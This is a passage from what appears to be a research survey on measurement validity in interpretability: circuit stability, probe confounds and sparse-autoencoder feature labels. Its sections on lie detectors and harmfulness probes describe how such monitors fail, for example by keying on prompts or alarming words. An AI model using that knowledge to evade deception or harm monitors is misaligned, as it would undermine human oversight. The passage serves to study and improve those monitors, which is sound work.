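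Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, had already measured the first two kinds in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Their tasks were identifying indirect objects, subject-verb agreement and *greater-than*, in which the model completes a span of years with a later year. They resampled each dataset with replacement 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of the eight combinations of model and task in their detailed results reached it.

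The circuit also depended on the method's settings. On the greater-than task, two settings of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with only three edges in common. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of the items, so the disagreement rate gives no reason to prefer either.

Wu and colleagues cite this earlier work as showing that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits, but its averages don't support that claim well. Across the same five combinations of model and task, average overlap was 0.80 under paraphrasing and about 0.43 under resampling. However, circuits averaged over whole datasets can't show whether individual templates use different edges, for the reason given in the fraud example.

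Some resampling variance comes from the scoring method. EAP-IG treats an activation as if it moved the same distance at every step. Wu and colleagues weight each gradient by the distance the activation really moved:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

The test used two GPT-2 and two Pythia models on the same three tasks, with four samples of 1,000 items for each task. The circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, but they weren't consistently more faithful.

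To study rephrasing, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 items. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Because of the overlap within groups, noise in single-item circuits can't explain the whole difference between the groups. The groups were less distinct in other tasks. For greater-than, most templates formed a continuum with no clear boundary.

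GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement was also the only combination of model and task to pass Méloux and colleagues' stability threshold, with an overlap of 1.00. The prompts were so simple that the researchers didn't try to paraphrase them. In generalizability theory's terms, they had fixed the template, so perfect stability under resampling isn't evidence about other templates.

In one case, Wu and colleagues swapped the circuits of two sentences, one beginning "The senators like to watch television shows and" and the other "The teachers the parent". The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared 164. On the first sentence, the full model favoured the correct verb form by 0.35 in probability, and the second sentence's circuit still favoured it by 0.26. On the second sentence, the full model favoured the correct form by 0.12, but the first sentence's circuit favoured the wrong form by 0.22.

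These sentences differ in grammar as well as wording. The next verb has to agree with the first noun in one and with the nearest noun in the other. The rule "find the subject" could describe both, but finding it takes different steps. The template results are therefore good evidence that one circuit doesn't cover all subject-verb agreement, but weaker evidence that paraphrasing alone changes the circuit.

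### Sparse training as a remedy

A model with few connections might have to use the same ones for every template. Wu and colleagues tested this on existing coding models whose training had forced most weights to zero. They used two tasks, closing a string with the right quotation mark and continuing a line after "else" or "elif" in Python.

Circuits found on different templates overlapped no more in a sparse model, with 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million, than in an ordinary model of similar quality. The average overlap for quotation marks was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary one, and for "else" and "elif" it was 0.39 in both. Among the sparse models, overlap rose as the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, from 0.31 to 0.34 for quotation marks and from 0.36 to 0.45 for "else" and "elif". But circuits for different tasks also overlapped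 more, so the sparser models may reuse their few connections across tasks without merging the templates into one procedure.

The overlap between templates is well above chance, although Wu and colleagues describe it as low. Each circuit contained about 5% of the model's edges, so two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03. The measured index of 0.31 means that two circuits of equal size share nearly half their edges. The templates in these coding models therefore overlap much more than the two groups in GPT-2 small do.

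### Extreme scores on single items

A circuit that scores well on average can still score very badly on a single item. Wu and colleagues found an item for which a circuit in GPT-2 small had a faithfulness about 20 away from the ideal value of 1, even though they had built the circuit for that item alone. For the same item, the distance was only 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit but reached about 80 with some larger circuits.

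Wu and colleagues attribute such scores mainly to division by a small number. Suppose the model's behaviour on an item is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21 (invented numbers). Faithfulness, the circuit's behaviour divided by the model's, is then 21, whereas a perfect match would give 1. If the model's behaviour were 1.00 and the circuit's 1.20, the same gap of 0.20 would give a faithfulness of 1.2. In the experiments, items with weak behaviour tended to have the ratios furthest from 1 but not the largest gaps. Wu and colleagues add that when the behaviour is stronger, the most important edges contribute much more and the minor ones only slightly more. A circuit of fixed size therefore leaves out a larger share of the total on a weak item.

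They recommend dividing the circuit's total behaviour over all items by the model's total, so that items where the model has only a weak preference hardly count. This is sensible for judging a circuit's average quality, and it supports their view that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. It is less suitable for explaining a particular answer, because when the model barely prefers one verb form, a gap of 0.20 can reverse the preference, and the pooled score would hide the reversal.

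### Circuits for individual prompts

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) studied how prompts group together on the indirect-object task, which earlier researchers had chosen for its simple algorithm. They wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced a circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly. For an attention head that attends to a particular token, their method identifies which earlier components caused the head to attend there, and the directions in activation space through which they did so.

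In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by the order of the names, with no clear subgroups by wording. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by wording instead. In Gemma-2 2B, they didn't divide cleanly by either property. A researcher who had studied only GPT-2 small might have concluded that wording doesn't matter for this task.

The two groups in GPT-2 small shared many components. One attention head that copies the answer appeared in both, but the summed signals it received at the final token had a negative cosine similarity. When the right name came second, several heads marked it as the second item of a pair, but when it came first, the model relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call such interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive.

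The groups were also clearer when the researchers compared connections and directions as well as components. So whether two prompts use "the same circuit" depends on how finely researchers describe circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured how much circuits overlap between items of the same task, across six tasks and five models, taking the top 10% of units for each item as its circuit. When the units were attention heads and whole MLP layers, a median of 88.6% of an item's circuit consisted of units that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the task's items. When the units were single neurons, the figure was 3.9%.

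But the coarser circuits weren't specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits also depended on the search method. The circuits two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while those EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### Defining a task by its circuit

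Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a single circuit for a task as people understand it, because people can express it in endlessly many templates. They propose defining a task as the set of items that engage the same circuit.

Defining a task as the set of items that share a circuit could make circuit claims more precise. The term "subject-verb agreement" leaves readers to guess which sentences a researcher had in mind. Under a circuit-based definition, researchers would measure which sentences belong to the task, and others could repeat the measurement if they knew the search method, the units and the required overlap. Anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour would also know that the circuit may not work on items outside the set.

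A claim of generality can then become true by definition. Suppose the fraud team finds a refusal circuit on direct requests, and the circuit fails on emails. Under the new definition, refusing fraudulent emails is a different task, so the circuit still covers every item of "its" task, however many kinds of request the team had to exclude. In the earlier notation for selection, $S$ (whether the rule keeps an item) is now identical to $Y$ (whether the circuit succeeds on it). The success rate among kept items is therefore always 1, which overstates the success rate in the whole domain by $1 - E[Y]$, the domain's failure rate. Readers will still take the name "fraud refusal circuit" to cover refusals of fraud in general.

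The definition also requires a clear way to tell whether two circuits are the same, which the data often don't provide. In the entity-binding experiment of Rai and colleagues, circuits for neighbouring list positions in Qwen2.5-7B overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth positions overlapped by 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, neighbouring positions would count as the same task, but the first and eighth would count as different tasks. If two variants use the same circuit, the circuit found on each should also work on the other, yet in 86 of the 136 pairs only one of the two did. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way yet to decide which templates use the same circuit.

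### Predictions that would make the definition informative

Defenders can reply that a model's internals need not follow human categories. Regrouping cases by mechanism is accepted in medicine, where doctors once grouped people with diabetes by their symptoms and now separate type 1 from type 2 by mechanism. Rai and colleagues likewise argue that the boundaries of a circuit should come from the model's computation rather than from a label fixed in advance. They treat their groups of items as hypotheses to test.

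This is a good reply, but we still need the ordinary notion of a task. Wu and colleagues' main finding about templates is that a model uses several circuits for one task. Under their definition that is impossible, since a second circuit would mean a second task. They also suggest that a more intelligent model might need only one circuit where current models use several. This comparison also requires defining the task in human terms.

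The medical distinction is informative because doctors can use it to predict things they didn't rely on when drawing it, such as which patients will die without insulin. Defining a task by its circuit requires a similar prediction, so researchers would have to say which new items belong to the task before testing the circuit on them, using a property they can identify in the prompt.

The results of Franco and colleagues suggest one such test. If name order determines the grouping in GPT-2 small, prompts in a sixteenth wording should fall into the two existing groups by name order. In Pythia-160M, a sufficiently different wording should form a new group. Disabling the edges specific to one group should also cause errors on new items from that group and leave the other group's answers mostly intact. If these predictions failed, the groups would only describe the original 15 wordings.

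Rai and colleagues ran a partial test of this kind. They grouped items by their edge scores, without telling the algorithm which variant each item came from, then found a circuit for each group and measured its faithfulness on held-out items. They focused on the seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other. In four of these pairs, different groups' circuits clearly covered different variants, but random groups also produced such a split in two of the seven. For the remaining pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. They also set the number of groups to match the number of variants, so the evidence that the method can discover tasks unaided is modest.

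Their data also indicate that edge overlap is a poor guide to whether a circuit will work on another variant. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs in which both circuits worked on the other variant, 0.55 for pairs in which only one did, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither did. A researcher who groups items by overlap therefore still has to test whether the circuit is faithful on new items in the group. The circuit can fail that test, so the claim that it explains the whole group is no longer true by definition.

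## Whether a score measures the concept or something that accompanies it

A direction that responds only to crime words, such as "fake" and "launder", could pass the fraud team's test. To find out whether its direction tracks fraud or the words that accompany it, the team has to measure both.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) asked psychologists to support a new test with two kinds of evidence. *Convergent* evidence shows that the test agrees with different methods of measuring the same trait. *Discriminant* evidence shows that it does not agree too closely with measures of other traits.

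One test of "social intelligence" lacked discriminant evidence, meaning that its scores gave little sign that social intelligence was a separate trait. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each part correlated more strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with the part of a general mental test that used a similar task.

Campbell and Fiske also wanted the methods to be as independent as possible. Agreement between very similar methods is evidence of reliability, and it becomes evidence of validity as the methods grow more different. If the fraud team fits a logistic regression to its 400 activations and the result agrees with the difference of means, that agreement is mostly evidence of reliability.

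To build a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, researchers measure several traits by several methods and correlate all the results. Suppose the team collects 500 varied requests and scores them with the fraud direction and with a second direction built to track crime vocabulary. Human raters grade the same requests for fraudulent purpose and crime vocabulary. The correlations in this example are invented.

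| | Fraud, probe | Vocabulary, probe | Fraud, raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, probe | 0.80 | | |
| Fraud, raters | 0.55 | 0.50 | |
| Vocabulary, raters | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The fraud direction correlates at 0.55 with the raters' fraud grades, which is convergent evidence. But it correlates more strongly, at 0.70, with their vocabulary grades, even though these differ from it in both trait and method. It also correlates at 0.80 with the vocabulary direction. The raters' fraud and vocabulary grades correlate at only 0.45, so the two directions have much more in common than the two concepts do.

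The team can ask how much of the 0.55 remains among requests with the same vocabulary grade. The partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.55 - 0.70 \times 0.45}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.70^2)(1 - 0.45^2)}} \approx 0.37$$

The same calculation for vocabulary, with the fraud grade held fixed, gives 0.61. The direction carries some information about fraud beyond the vocabulary, but it follows the vocabulary more closely.

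Noise in the raters' grades could change this interpretation, because raters can spot a crime word more easily than they can judge a hidden purpose. If the fraud grades had a reliability of 0.60 and the vocabulary grades were perfectly reliable, correcting for the noise would raise the 0.55 for fraud to $0.55/\sqrt{0.60} \approx 0.71$, about the same as the figure for vocabulary.

*EviDial* (2026) reports a matrix of correlations between language-model judgements about depression, with nine symptoms as traits and five protocols as methods. The average correlation was 0.738 for the same symptom under different protocols and 0.309 for different symptoms under the same protocol. A valid measure should produce a higher correlation for the same symptom, as happened here, but the paper does not treat this as confirmation of validity. If the five protocols share errors, their agreement is closer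 to evidence of reliability than of validity.

### Two scores with the same AUROC

AUROC doesn't show whether a score measures only the concept or mixes it with something else. Klein proves this with a short example. Let $T$ be 1 for a fraud request and 0 for any other request, and let $N$ be 1 if the request contains crime words and 0 if not. The example compares the scores $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + aN$, where $0 < a < 1$.

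1. Every fraud request has $s_2 \ge 1$ and every other request has $s_2 \le a < 1$, so $s_2$, like $s_1$, ranks all positives above all negatives and has an AUROC of 1.
2. Adding crime words without changing the purpose raises $s_2$ by $a$ and leaves $s_1$ where it was.

Here $N$ is a *nuisance attribute*, a property distinct from the concept that may go along with it in the data.

When scores are noisy, the contaminated score can even have a higher AUROC than the pure one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both scores carry noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, $a$ is 0.5, and crime words appear in 90% of fraud requests but only 10% of honest ones. The pure score then has an AUROC of 0.92 and the contaminated score 0.97, because crime words usually indicate fraud. If the team tests only fraud requests without crime words against honest requests with them, the pure score's AUROC is still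 0.92, but the contaminated score's falls to 0.76.

### Editing one attribute at a time

Klein measured how much probes differ in this respect with edits that change only the nuisance. In restaurant reviews, the concept was the writer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. In short biographies, the concept was whether the subject was a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. In Amazon reviews, the concept was negative sentiment, and Klein separately tested two nuisances, negation words such as "not" and first-person words such as "I".

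Klein built 70 linear scores for each of these four settings in each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using three methods, with ten variants in total, at each of seven layers. The methods were difference of means, logistic regression and partial least squares, which looks for directions that vary together with the labels. Klein also controlled how often the concept and nuisance went together in the training data. At the highest level, nine in ten reviews that praised the service also praised the food, and nine in ten that criticised the service also criticised the food.

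People had written the restaurant edits, and a language model made the others, for example by swapping a biography's pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. Two judge models then compared the texts in each pair, without knowing which one had been edited or what was supposed to change. Klein kept a pair only if both judges found the concept unchanged and saw no loss of fluency or other major change. The judges also had to agree that the nuisance had changed, except in the Amazon reviews, where Klein used a word list to check this. For comparison, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms.

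The table gives the results for the most strongly correlated training data. It includes only scores whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01. Sensitivity is the average change in score after a nuisance edit, divided by the gap between the two classes' average scores.

| Concept | Nuisance | Edits kept | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
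| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 41% | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 93% | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative sentiment | First person | 68% | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| Negative sentiment | Negation | 58% | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

In Qwen, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score 54% to 83% of the way from one class to the other, even though the probes had AUROCs of about 0.97. The median change after placebo edits was 0.01 to 0.06.

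A higher AUROC didn't reliably indicate more or less sensitivity. Among competitive scores, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting and model. Convergent evidence didn't reliably indicate sensitivity either. When people edited the opinion of the service, all the near-best service scores moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, as they should, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

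The two Amazon settings show that the probes' sensitivity comes from correlations in the training sample. In ordinary reviews, negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. The probes were trained on data in which each nuisance went with negative sentiment equally often. They relied more on first-person words (median sensitivity 0.12 to 0.17) than on negation (0.05 to 0.06), although first-person words were linked to negative sentiment only in the training sample.

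When Klein removed the correlation from the training data, the near-best scores in the biography and Amazon settings had sensitivities within 0.08 of zero, but the service scores in Qwen still had sensitivities of 0.02 to 0.28. One reason is that the model's directions for service and food overlap (cosine similarity 0.65 to 0.83), so a method such as difference of means can't fully separate them even with balanced data.

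Klein also tested an easy way to choose a better probe, which requires labels for the nuisance but no edits. The researcher picks the probe with the highest AUROC on cases where concept and nuisance disagree, such as good service with bad food, instead of the one with the highest AUROC on all the development data. In Qwen, this lowered sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 for service and from 0.22 to 0.13 for occupation. Ordinary AUROC fell by an average of at most 0.012 in any setting. Sensitivity fell further, to 0.34 for service and 0.03 for occupation, when the candidates included probes from which Klein had first removed the directions that separate nuisance values within each class.

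The criterion is for choosing among candidates that already work, and it would be a poor test of validity by itself. If the concept and the nuisance always disagree in the selected cases, a score that measures only the nuisance will rank those cases perfectly once its sign is reversed.

The judges' filter is also a selection rule. Agreement between the two judges was poor to moderate, and one of them was the model that had written the artificial edits. Klein checked the filter against human labels for the restaurant reviews. About 94% of the accepted pairs were correct, but the judges had rejected half of the good ones. On these reviews, the sensitivities of the near-best service scores in Qwen ranged from 0.61 to 1.15 on all the human edits, but from 0.46 to 0.89 on the accepted ones. The ranking of the probes changed little, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the exact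 figures.

### How the items bring in the nuisance

Paired prompts introduce a confound when the two sides differ in more than the concept. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image editing. If the prompts for an age direction contrast "a young woman" with "an old man", moving along the direction changes gender as well as age. The paper addresses this by having a language model write balanced pairs.

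Labelled training sets cause the same problem even when the concept and the nuisance only tend to occur together. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that a probe trained on such data will almost inevitably use the nuisance. Training favours probes that separate the classes by a wide margin, and any attribute that usually matches the label helps widen that margin.

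*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) showed that many lie detectors measure something that accompanies lying rather than lying itself. Several earlier teams had trained probes on sets in which the honest examples followed an instruction to be honest and the dishonest ones an instruction to deceive. In some of these sets, the same true statements followed both instructions, so only the instruction differed. A probe trained this way can succeed by detecting the instruction. To test this, the researchers had models answer factual questions as a helpful assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther. In Llama 3.3 70B, two of the earlier probes separated true answers from false ones with AUROCs of 0.862 and 0.901. When both answers were placed after the character's prompt, the AUROCs fell to 0.438 and 0.328. The AUROC of a probe whose training pairs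 had shared a prompt barely changed, going from 0.906 to 0.901.

If the probes had relied only on the prompt, removing that signal would have left them with an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance. They fell below 0.5 because the new arrangement also reversed other signals. After a flat-earther's prompt, the true answer goes against the instruction, and the model is less likely to give it. To test obedience separately, the researchers asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4, so they tended to rate the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more truthful.

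Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included questions whose instructions demanded the wrong answer. When both answers followed the character's prompt, it scored 0.976, compared with 0.885 for a similar probe trained without those questions. It also got a perfect score on the obedience test, but that result is less informative because they had designed the training data to break the link between correct answers and obedient ones.

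Harmfulness probes are the closest match to the fraud example. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another. Accuracy on held-out requests was above 98%, but simple classifiers based on word counts also reached 84% to 100%. The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful content but keep the sentence pattern, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless. They also misclassified 40% to 80% of safe questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

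When a language model paraphrased the harmless replacements, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the instructional pattern. But some of the replacements were odd English ("lauder clothes"), and paraphrasing may have fixed that too, so the pattern may not fully explain the rise.

### Separating concepts with known labels

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, examined how strongly two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, must be correlated in training before the correlation damages a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They controlled the correlation by using a grammar to generate about 382,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. In Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, probes tracked their concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, and then got worse.

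That threshold doesn't apply to every pair of concepts. When concept and nuisance agreed in 70% of Klein's training texts, a correlation of 0.4, the near-best probes for occupation and for sentiment had sensitivities of at most 0.14. The near-best service probes in Qwen already had sensitivities of 0.15 to 0.54. Opinions of food and service have overlapping directions in the model, so a weaker correlation is enough to make a probe confuse them.

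On input text, most of the SAE features that Mueller and colleagues tested predicted only one concept, although it generally took about ten features to capture a concept fully. But when the researchers turned up the feature that correlated best with a concept, other concepts changed too. They defined selectivity as the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in all the unrelated ones. With nearly uncorrelated training data, three SAE designs in Gemma had average selectivities of 0.25 to 0.45.

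A selectivity of 0.25 means that the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. Each case had seven to nine unrelated categories, so on average an unrelated category moved about half as far as the target. Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times its highest activation on the training text, and the side effects might be smaller at ordinary strengths.

### When the nuisance belongs to the concept

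People use words such as "launder" when they ask for help with fraud, so a fraud score should arguably respond to them. Campbell and Fiske accept the general point that one tester may want to measure a response habit that another treats as unwanted, such as a tendency to agree with every statement.

Two groups of researchers disagree about which false statements count as lies. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested deception probes on false statements made without intent to deceive, including sarcasm, an actor's recital and the beliefs of a medieval peasant. They labelled all of these statements honest and found that the probes often flagged them as deceptive. Von Klinski and colleagues labelled a medieval physician's false answers as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe that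 reacts to a medieval character's false beliefs is therefore wrong in the first study and right in the second. Both groups tested probes from the same earlier paper, and improving those probes by one standard could make them worse by the other.

Whether the fraud team's score can rely on crime words depends on what the team claims. An alarm can use them as evidence as long as they accompany fraud in the company's traffic about as often as they did in the test. But if the team claims its direction represents fraudulent purpose, the score should stay low for a shopkeeper who asks how to stop people stealing from the till. Before looking at any scores, the team can settle most such cases by listing the prompt edits that should leave the score unchanged.

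Some attributes can't be edited without changing something else. Changing "not good" to "bad" removes a negation but also makes the opinion harsher. Klein found that negation edits moved the scores somewhat even when the training data contained no correlation, and suspects this was because the edits also changed the opinion. If no edit can change the nuisance attribute without also changing the concept, a change in the score isn't evidence of a fault.

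### Nuisances that nobody has listed

A probe can pass tests for several known nuisances and still fail because of one that wasn't tested. One of the lie detectors adds the question "Did you lie?" and reads the activations at the model's answer. In Gemma 4 31B, it had a near-perfect AUROC on all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues designed for particular nuisances, but its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt. The researchers infer that it probably tracks something they haven't identified.

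Campbell and Fiske thought this ambiguity was unavoidable with any single way of measuring, which they said allows a "subinfinity" of interpretations. They compared it to looking with one eye at a distorted room built to appear normal from one spot. Many room shapes would produce the same image, but opening the other eye rules out most of them. A discriminant test likewise strengthens a claim by ruling out particular alternative interpretations, even if others remain.

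Researchers can also look for rival explanations systematically. The fraud team could train a word-count classifier on its two groups of sentences to see which words distinguish them, since the score might reflect any difference between the groups rather than fraud. Noël found the format differences in the evaluation-awareness prompts this way. The method would miss a difference in tone that doesn't depend on particular words, so the team should also ask people to describe how the groups differ.

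An attribute does harm only if, in actual use, it sometimes appears without the concept or the concept appears without it. As an invented example, suppose crime words have a sensitivity of 0.6 but appear in only 2% of honest requests, while bluntness has a sensitivity of 0.3 and appears in 30% of them. Crime words then raise the average honest score by 0.012 of the class gap, and bluntness raises it by 0.09. The team should deal with bluntness first, even though a single crime word moves the score further. Klein recommends that anyone who says a direction measures a concept name the plausible nuisances and report a test for each, so that readers can see which alternative explanations the evidence has ruled out.

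## Whether a feature's label fits the text on which it is active

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) get their labels only after training, from texts on which they are active. The choice of texts therefore affects both the label and the test of the label.

### How a feature gets its label

People can't read examples for a million features, so language models do most of the labelling. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues apply a typical version of the procedure to SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B:

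1. The researchers run the model and its SAE over 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each and record where each feature is active and how strongly.
2. They give an *explainer* model the ten passages with the strongest activations and ask it to describe the common pattern in one or two sentences.
3. They give a *scorer* model the description and a set of passages, and ask it to predict the feature's activity.

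In a scoring test called *detection*, a scorer uses only a feature's label to separate the ten passages on which the feature is most active from ten random passages on which it is inactive. The scorer's performance is reported as an AUROC. Both choices of passages make the label look better than it is.

Suppose an SAE feature has the label "requests for help with fraud", and people check whether the label fits each of the 100,000 passages in a collection (the numbers in this example are invented).

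| | Fits the label | Doesn't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Feature inactive | 600 | 98,600 | 99,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

*Precision* is the share of passages activating the feature that fit its label, here 400/800 = 0.5. *Sensitivity* is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature, here 400/1,000 = 0.4. In Messick's terms, low precision is a sign of construct-irrelevant variance, and low sensitivity is a sign of construct underrepresentation.

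The detection test would probably reveal neither problem. Suppose the label fits 95 of the 100 passages with the strongest activations, 195 of the next 300, and 110 of the weakest 400. The ten strongest may well all fit. Only 600 of the 99,200 inactive passages fit, so there is a 94% chance that none of ten chosen at random do. If all ten of the strongest fit and none of the ten inactive ones do, a scorer that applies the label correctly will get a perfect AUROC of 1.

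Random negatives also can't distinguish between rival labels. If the ten strongest passages are all about fake invoices, the label "requests about invoices" would do as well as a label about fraud, because random text rarely mentions invoices. To choose between the labels, researchers need honest requests about invoices and fraud requests that don't involve invoices. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that SAEs can yield plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, so even a label that passes such a test may not describe something the model has learned.

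The problem with top examples is older than SAEs. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. The sentences from one dataset that most strongly activated a neuron seemed to share a simple concept, but the top sentences from another dataset suggested a different one. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list this result among the reasons researchers turned away from neurons, but a label for an SAE feature can be wrong for the same reason.

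Sampling more widely only partly helps. According to van der Ben and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments, descriptions based on the strongest examples are concise and specific but don't capture the full range of activations. Descriptions based on random active passages cover more contexts, while those based on samples from every level of activation can be too broad.

### Matching texts that leave the feature inactive

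In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured a feature's sensitivity without using its label, so a badly worded label could not lower the score. They searched 2 million tokens for text that activated the feature and cut out 15 short excerpts, including the ten with the strongest activations. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts like these excerpts. The feature's sensitivity was the share of the new texts that activated it.

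The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. From a sample of 10,000 features, Tian and colleagues dropped those with fewer than 15 examples in the 2 million tokens. They also shortened each feature's excerpts and dropped any feature that was inactive on more than a tenth of the shortened versions, which left only 2,061 features.

An automated test gave 1,347 features a label score of at least 0.9, and 94% of these were active on more than half of the ten new texts. The other 82 were active on half or fewer, including 23 active on at most two. Ten texts give only a rough estimate, so some of the 82 may have a higher sensitivity than these results suggest. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would be active on five or fewer texts about 15% of the time.

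Poor imitations could also have produced low scores, so Tian and colleagues had people compare the texts with a feature's real examples. The judges didn't know which texts were new, real or from other features. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of real excerpts. Poor imitation therefore explains little of the failure.

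The 6% failure rate applies only to features that passed the filters, which removed 79% of the sample. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining features may lean towards simpler ones that don't depend on long contexts. The rate among rare or context-dependent features could be quite different. Label scores correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24), so a good label score can't replace measuring sensitivity.

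Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, so the share of matching texts that left a feature inactive roughly doubled. The filters removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, so the two groups aren't fully comparable, but sensitivity still fell with SAE size when Tian and colleagues controlled for how often features were active.

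One known cause of low sensitivity is *feature absorption*. Suppose the model represents a text about algebra as the sum of a mathematics direction $m$ and an algebra direction $a$. An SAE can rebuild this sum in two ways:

$$x = m + a \quad\text{(two active features)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = d,\ \ d = m + a \quad\text{(one active feature)}$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent algebra text with a mathematics feature and an algebra feature, or with an algebra feature alone that absorbs the mathematics direction. Both are equally accurate, but training favours the second because it uses fewer active features. The mathematics feature is then inactive on algebra. The text on which it is active is still all about mathematics, so those examples don't show that it misses algebra. Similarly, a "fraud" feature might be inactive on fake invoices because a narrower feature covers them.

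Wide dictionaries have room for more of these narrow features, which could explain part of the decline with size. But Tian and colleagues found the same decline in Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to solve the problems of large dictionaries.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a different cause in *TopK* SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features for each activation. They measured sensitivity by paraphrasing texts and checking whether the features active on the original stayed active. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$. For rare features, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128. Dictionary size made almost no difference.

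A larger $k$ includes features whose scores barely clear the cutoff, and a small change in wording can push them below it. Among the active features nearest the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. The strongest examples therefore probably come from the range of scores where a feature is most stable, and the explainer model's examples come from the same range.

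Common features stayed above 0.95, partly because of how they are defined. Huang and colleagues count a feature as common if it is active on at least half of all activations, so it would often be active on a paraphrase whatever the text meant. They also note that some rare features may track particular words, and those features should stop being active when a paraphrase removes the words.

The two studies had different results on how sensitivity changes with the number of active features. Tian and colleagues found that SAEs with more active features had higher average sensitivity, while Huang and colleagues found that rare features became less sensitive. The studies used different SAEs, texts and groups of features, and it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

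### Scores and rankings that change with the sample

The score for a label also depends on how researchers run the test. Besides detection, van der Ben and colleagues tried three other methods:

- In *simulation*, the scorer predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- In *fuzzing*, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description.
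- For *purity*, the scorer rates how clearly natural passages express the described concept, and the score is high if the clearest ones have the strongest activations.

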